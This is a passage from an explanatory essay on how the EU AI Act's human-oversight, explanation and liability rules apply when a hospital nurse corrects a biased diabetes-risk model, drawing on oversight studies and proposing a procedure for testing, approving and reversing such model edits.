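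The right may not apply to her, because the nurse makes the final decision. However, the Court ruled in an earlier case about the credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can be an automated decision if the recipient draws strongly on it. A ward that almost always followed the flags might come under this rule. The AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, but only for Annex III systems. This right could help a refused loan applicant but not a patient whose hospital used a medical device outside Annex III.

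None of these rights amounts to control over the model, because even a successful challenge changes only one decision. But patients' requests can help steer the model if the hospital collects them. If 25 of 30 explanations in one month include the same clinic, the nurse has a better case for her correction.

### Whether human oversight works

The AI Act relies on competent people with explanations and an override to catch at least some errors. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 clinicians on written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73.0% accurate. A normal model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with explanations. A deliberately biased model, which for instance overpredicted pneumonia in very old patients, lowered it by 11.3 points,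 or 9.1 with explanations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The clinicians could have rejected the bad advice in both cases. The explanations were images that highlighted parts of an X-ray, so a list that named the clinic might do better.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Combinations tended to do well where people were better than the AI to begin with. The nurse may be better than the model at spotting a strange referral pattern, even if she is worse at estimating risk from glucose.

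People can catch a system's errors in their own jobs. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff who screened calls to a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania. A technical fault had given some families the wrong risk score. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval. They also had information about the family that the score did not show.

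Oversight is also hard to sustain. Baum and colleagues call oversight that only reacts to outputs "empirically fragile", noting that people's attention drifts and anomalies start to look normal. This is an argument for steering, because if the nurse corrects the clinic's influence once, she doesn't have to notice it in every score.

Regulators have no agreed way to tell effective oversight from a formality. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) notes that nobody has settled when an overseer understands a system's limits well enough or recognises automation bias. Calero Valdez, Heine and colleagues made a similar complaint in *The European commitment to human-centered technology*, before the EU AI Act was final. They want human-factors researchers to define the Act's terms, and they warn that people judge risks differently when they feel in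 control.

### Responsibility without power

If oversight often fails, a law that requires it may do harm by giving people someone to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that the human nearest a failure can take the blame and so protect the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Her examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France Flight 447. Green (2022) reviewed 41 policies in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. He similarly argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies make faulty systems look acceptable.

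The Act doesn't rely on the nurse alone, as its defenders can point out. Providers must also meet requirements on data, accuracy and risk management, and Article 14 gives oversight a particular role in dealing with the risks that remain. Hospitals must give overseers authority, training and support, so a hospital that assigned a nurse to oversee a score but didn't let her reject it would break the law. These duties are a good answer to the charge that the Act makes the nurse a scapegoat on purpose, but a weaker one to the charge that she will become one anyway, because without a test for effective oversight a hospital can give her formal authority and too little time to use it. The Omnibus has also softened the general duty to train staff about AI by stating that organisations need not guarantee any specific level of knowledge.

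Green would require the institution to show that a system suits the task and to provide evidence that people can oversee it, then submit this case to public review. The hospital could do much the same on a smaller scale by running the steering trial before giving nurses any responsibility for the model.

Steering gives the nurse more power than an override does, but it can also make her easier to blame. If a patient is harmed after her edit, the log will contain her name but not those of the people who built the control, wrote the instructions or failed to check the result. The hospital should therefore separate the right to propose an edit from the power to release it.

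### Taking the nurse's correction from proposal to release

The following procedure assumes that the provider's plan allows hospitals to remove the clinic field. No study has tested the whole procedure, and some steps are better supported than others.

| Step | Who does it | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Propose the correction | Any nurse or doctor who uses the scores | Evidence from prototypes |
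| Check it against the plan | The hospital's regulatory staff, with the provider | Law, with gaps in the guidance |
| Test a separate copy | Technical staff | Evidence that edits can miss their target |
| Approve it | A senior clinician who didn't propose it | Judgement |
| Run it beside the old version | Technical staff | Statistics, and judgement about acceptable risk |
| Tell the people affected | The clinician who approved it | Mostly judgement |
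| Reverse it if necessary | Any senior nurse or doctor on duty | Judgement |
| Answer for harm | The provider, the hospital or both | Law and moral argument |

In her proposal, the nurse should state the fault, the model's purpose, her reason and the patients whose results she wants to change. Some evidence supports letting ordinary staff do this. In a study by Bhattacharya and colleagues, most of the 74 healthcare workers who edited training data raised a prototype's accuracy within ten minutes, and 32 of the 74 had at most three years' experience. But their edits were never used in patient care. If the nurse's evidence suggests that patients are being harmed, the hospital should decide at once whether to suspend the model, because testing a correction could take weeks.

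Regulatory staff then check whether the edit is within the plan. If it isn't, they send the nurse's evidence to the provider, who can assess the change and offer it to every hospital. This will be slower, but it keeps the hospital from accidentally becoming a provider.

Technical staff test the edit on a copy of the model and check that the model has not started relying on the laboratory instead of the clinic. They then repeat the measurements from the steering trial, including accuracy for different patient groups. For some groups they may need sensitive data, such as ethnicity. The Omnibus allows deployers to use such data to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary and under safeguards that include deleting the data afterwards.

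The test results aren't enough to decide whether to release the edit. The table shows why, using the earlier group of 200 patients with the same measurements. In that group, 65 patients at the clinic and 35 elsewhere have diabetes.

| Version | Cases found | Cases missed | Healthy people sent for tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, which flags only the clinic's patients | 65 | 35 | 35 |
| Clinic's weight set to 0, same threshold | 0 | 100 | 0 |
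| Clinic's weight set to 0, threshold lowered to −0.7 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Both edited versions do what the nurse asked, because patients with equal measurements get equal results. One misses everyone with diabetes in this group, and the other sends all 200 people for tests. The hospital therefore has to approve the edit and the threshold together. The approver should be the clinician who is responsible for the screening programme and knows how many tests the laboratory can do. The hospital would be sensible to ask patients' representatives too, since both kinds of error harm patients.

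Next, the new version runs silently on current patients while staff still use the old one. If none of 100 patients shows a dangerous change, the true rate could still be almost 3%, because a fault that affects 3% of patients has about a 5% chance of affecting none of 100. If none of 300 patients shows one, the limit falls to about 1%. Clinicians have to decide which rate they can accept.

Before the release, everyone who uses the scores should know what will change and why, including doctors on other wards and anyone who runs a system that takes the scores as input. The Act requires employers to tell staff before they introduce a high-risk system at work, but doesn't clearly require a notice for each edit. It also requires informing people when a system makes decisions about them, but only for systems listed in Annex III. A hospital with a medical device outside that list would have to decide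 for itself what to tell patients, and it should at least contact those whose earlier result was probably wrong.

Technical staff make the edit reversible by keeping the old model, its threshold and its explanations as one package, so that they are restored together. The approver should decide before the release what will trigger a return to the old version, for example two missed cases in a week that the old version would have flagged. Restoring the old version does not undo decisions made with the edited one. If the ward scores 40 patients a day and the edited version ran for ten days, staff must score 400 patients again and call back those whose results differ in a way that matters. To do this, they need to know which version scored each patient. The Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short for this, since a missed case of diabetes can take years to be discovered.

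If a patient is harmed, the first legal question is who was responsible for the product. The company remains the provider after an edit within the plan, but the hospital becomes the provider if it makes a substantial modification. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software put on the market after 9 December 2026, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control can become liable as its manufacturer. Claims for negligent care still depend on national law.

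Baum and colleagues argue that a person who sets the conditions for an AI agent in advance is morally answerable to those it harms, even if she is not at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. In steering, this suggests that the clinician who approved the edit is more answerable than the nurse who proposed it, since the clinician saw the test results and could have refused. Baum and colleagues also separate failures by where they occur, which helps identify who else should answer. The hospital may have approved the wrong goal. The software may have translated "ignore the clinic" into deleting one column, or the retrained model may have relied on the laboratory instead. The staff who were supposed to inspect the results may not have done so.
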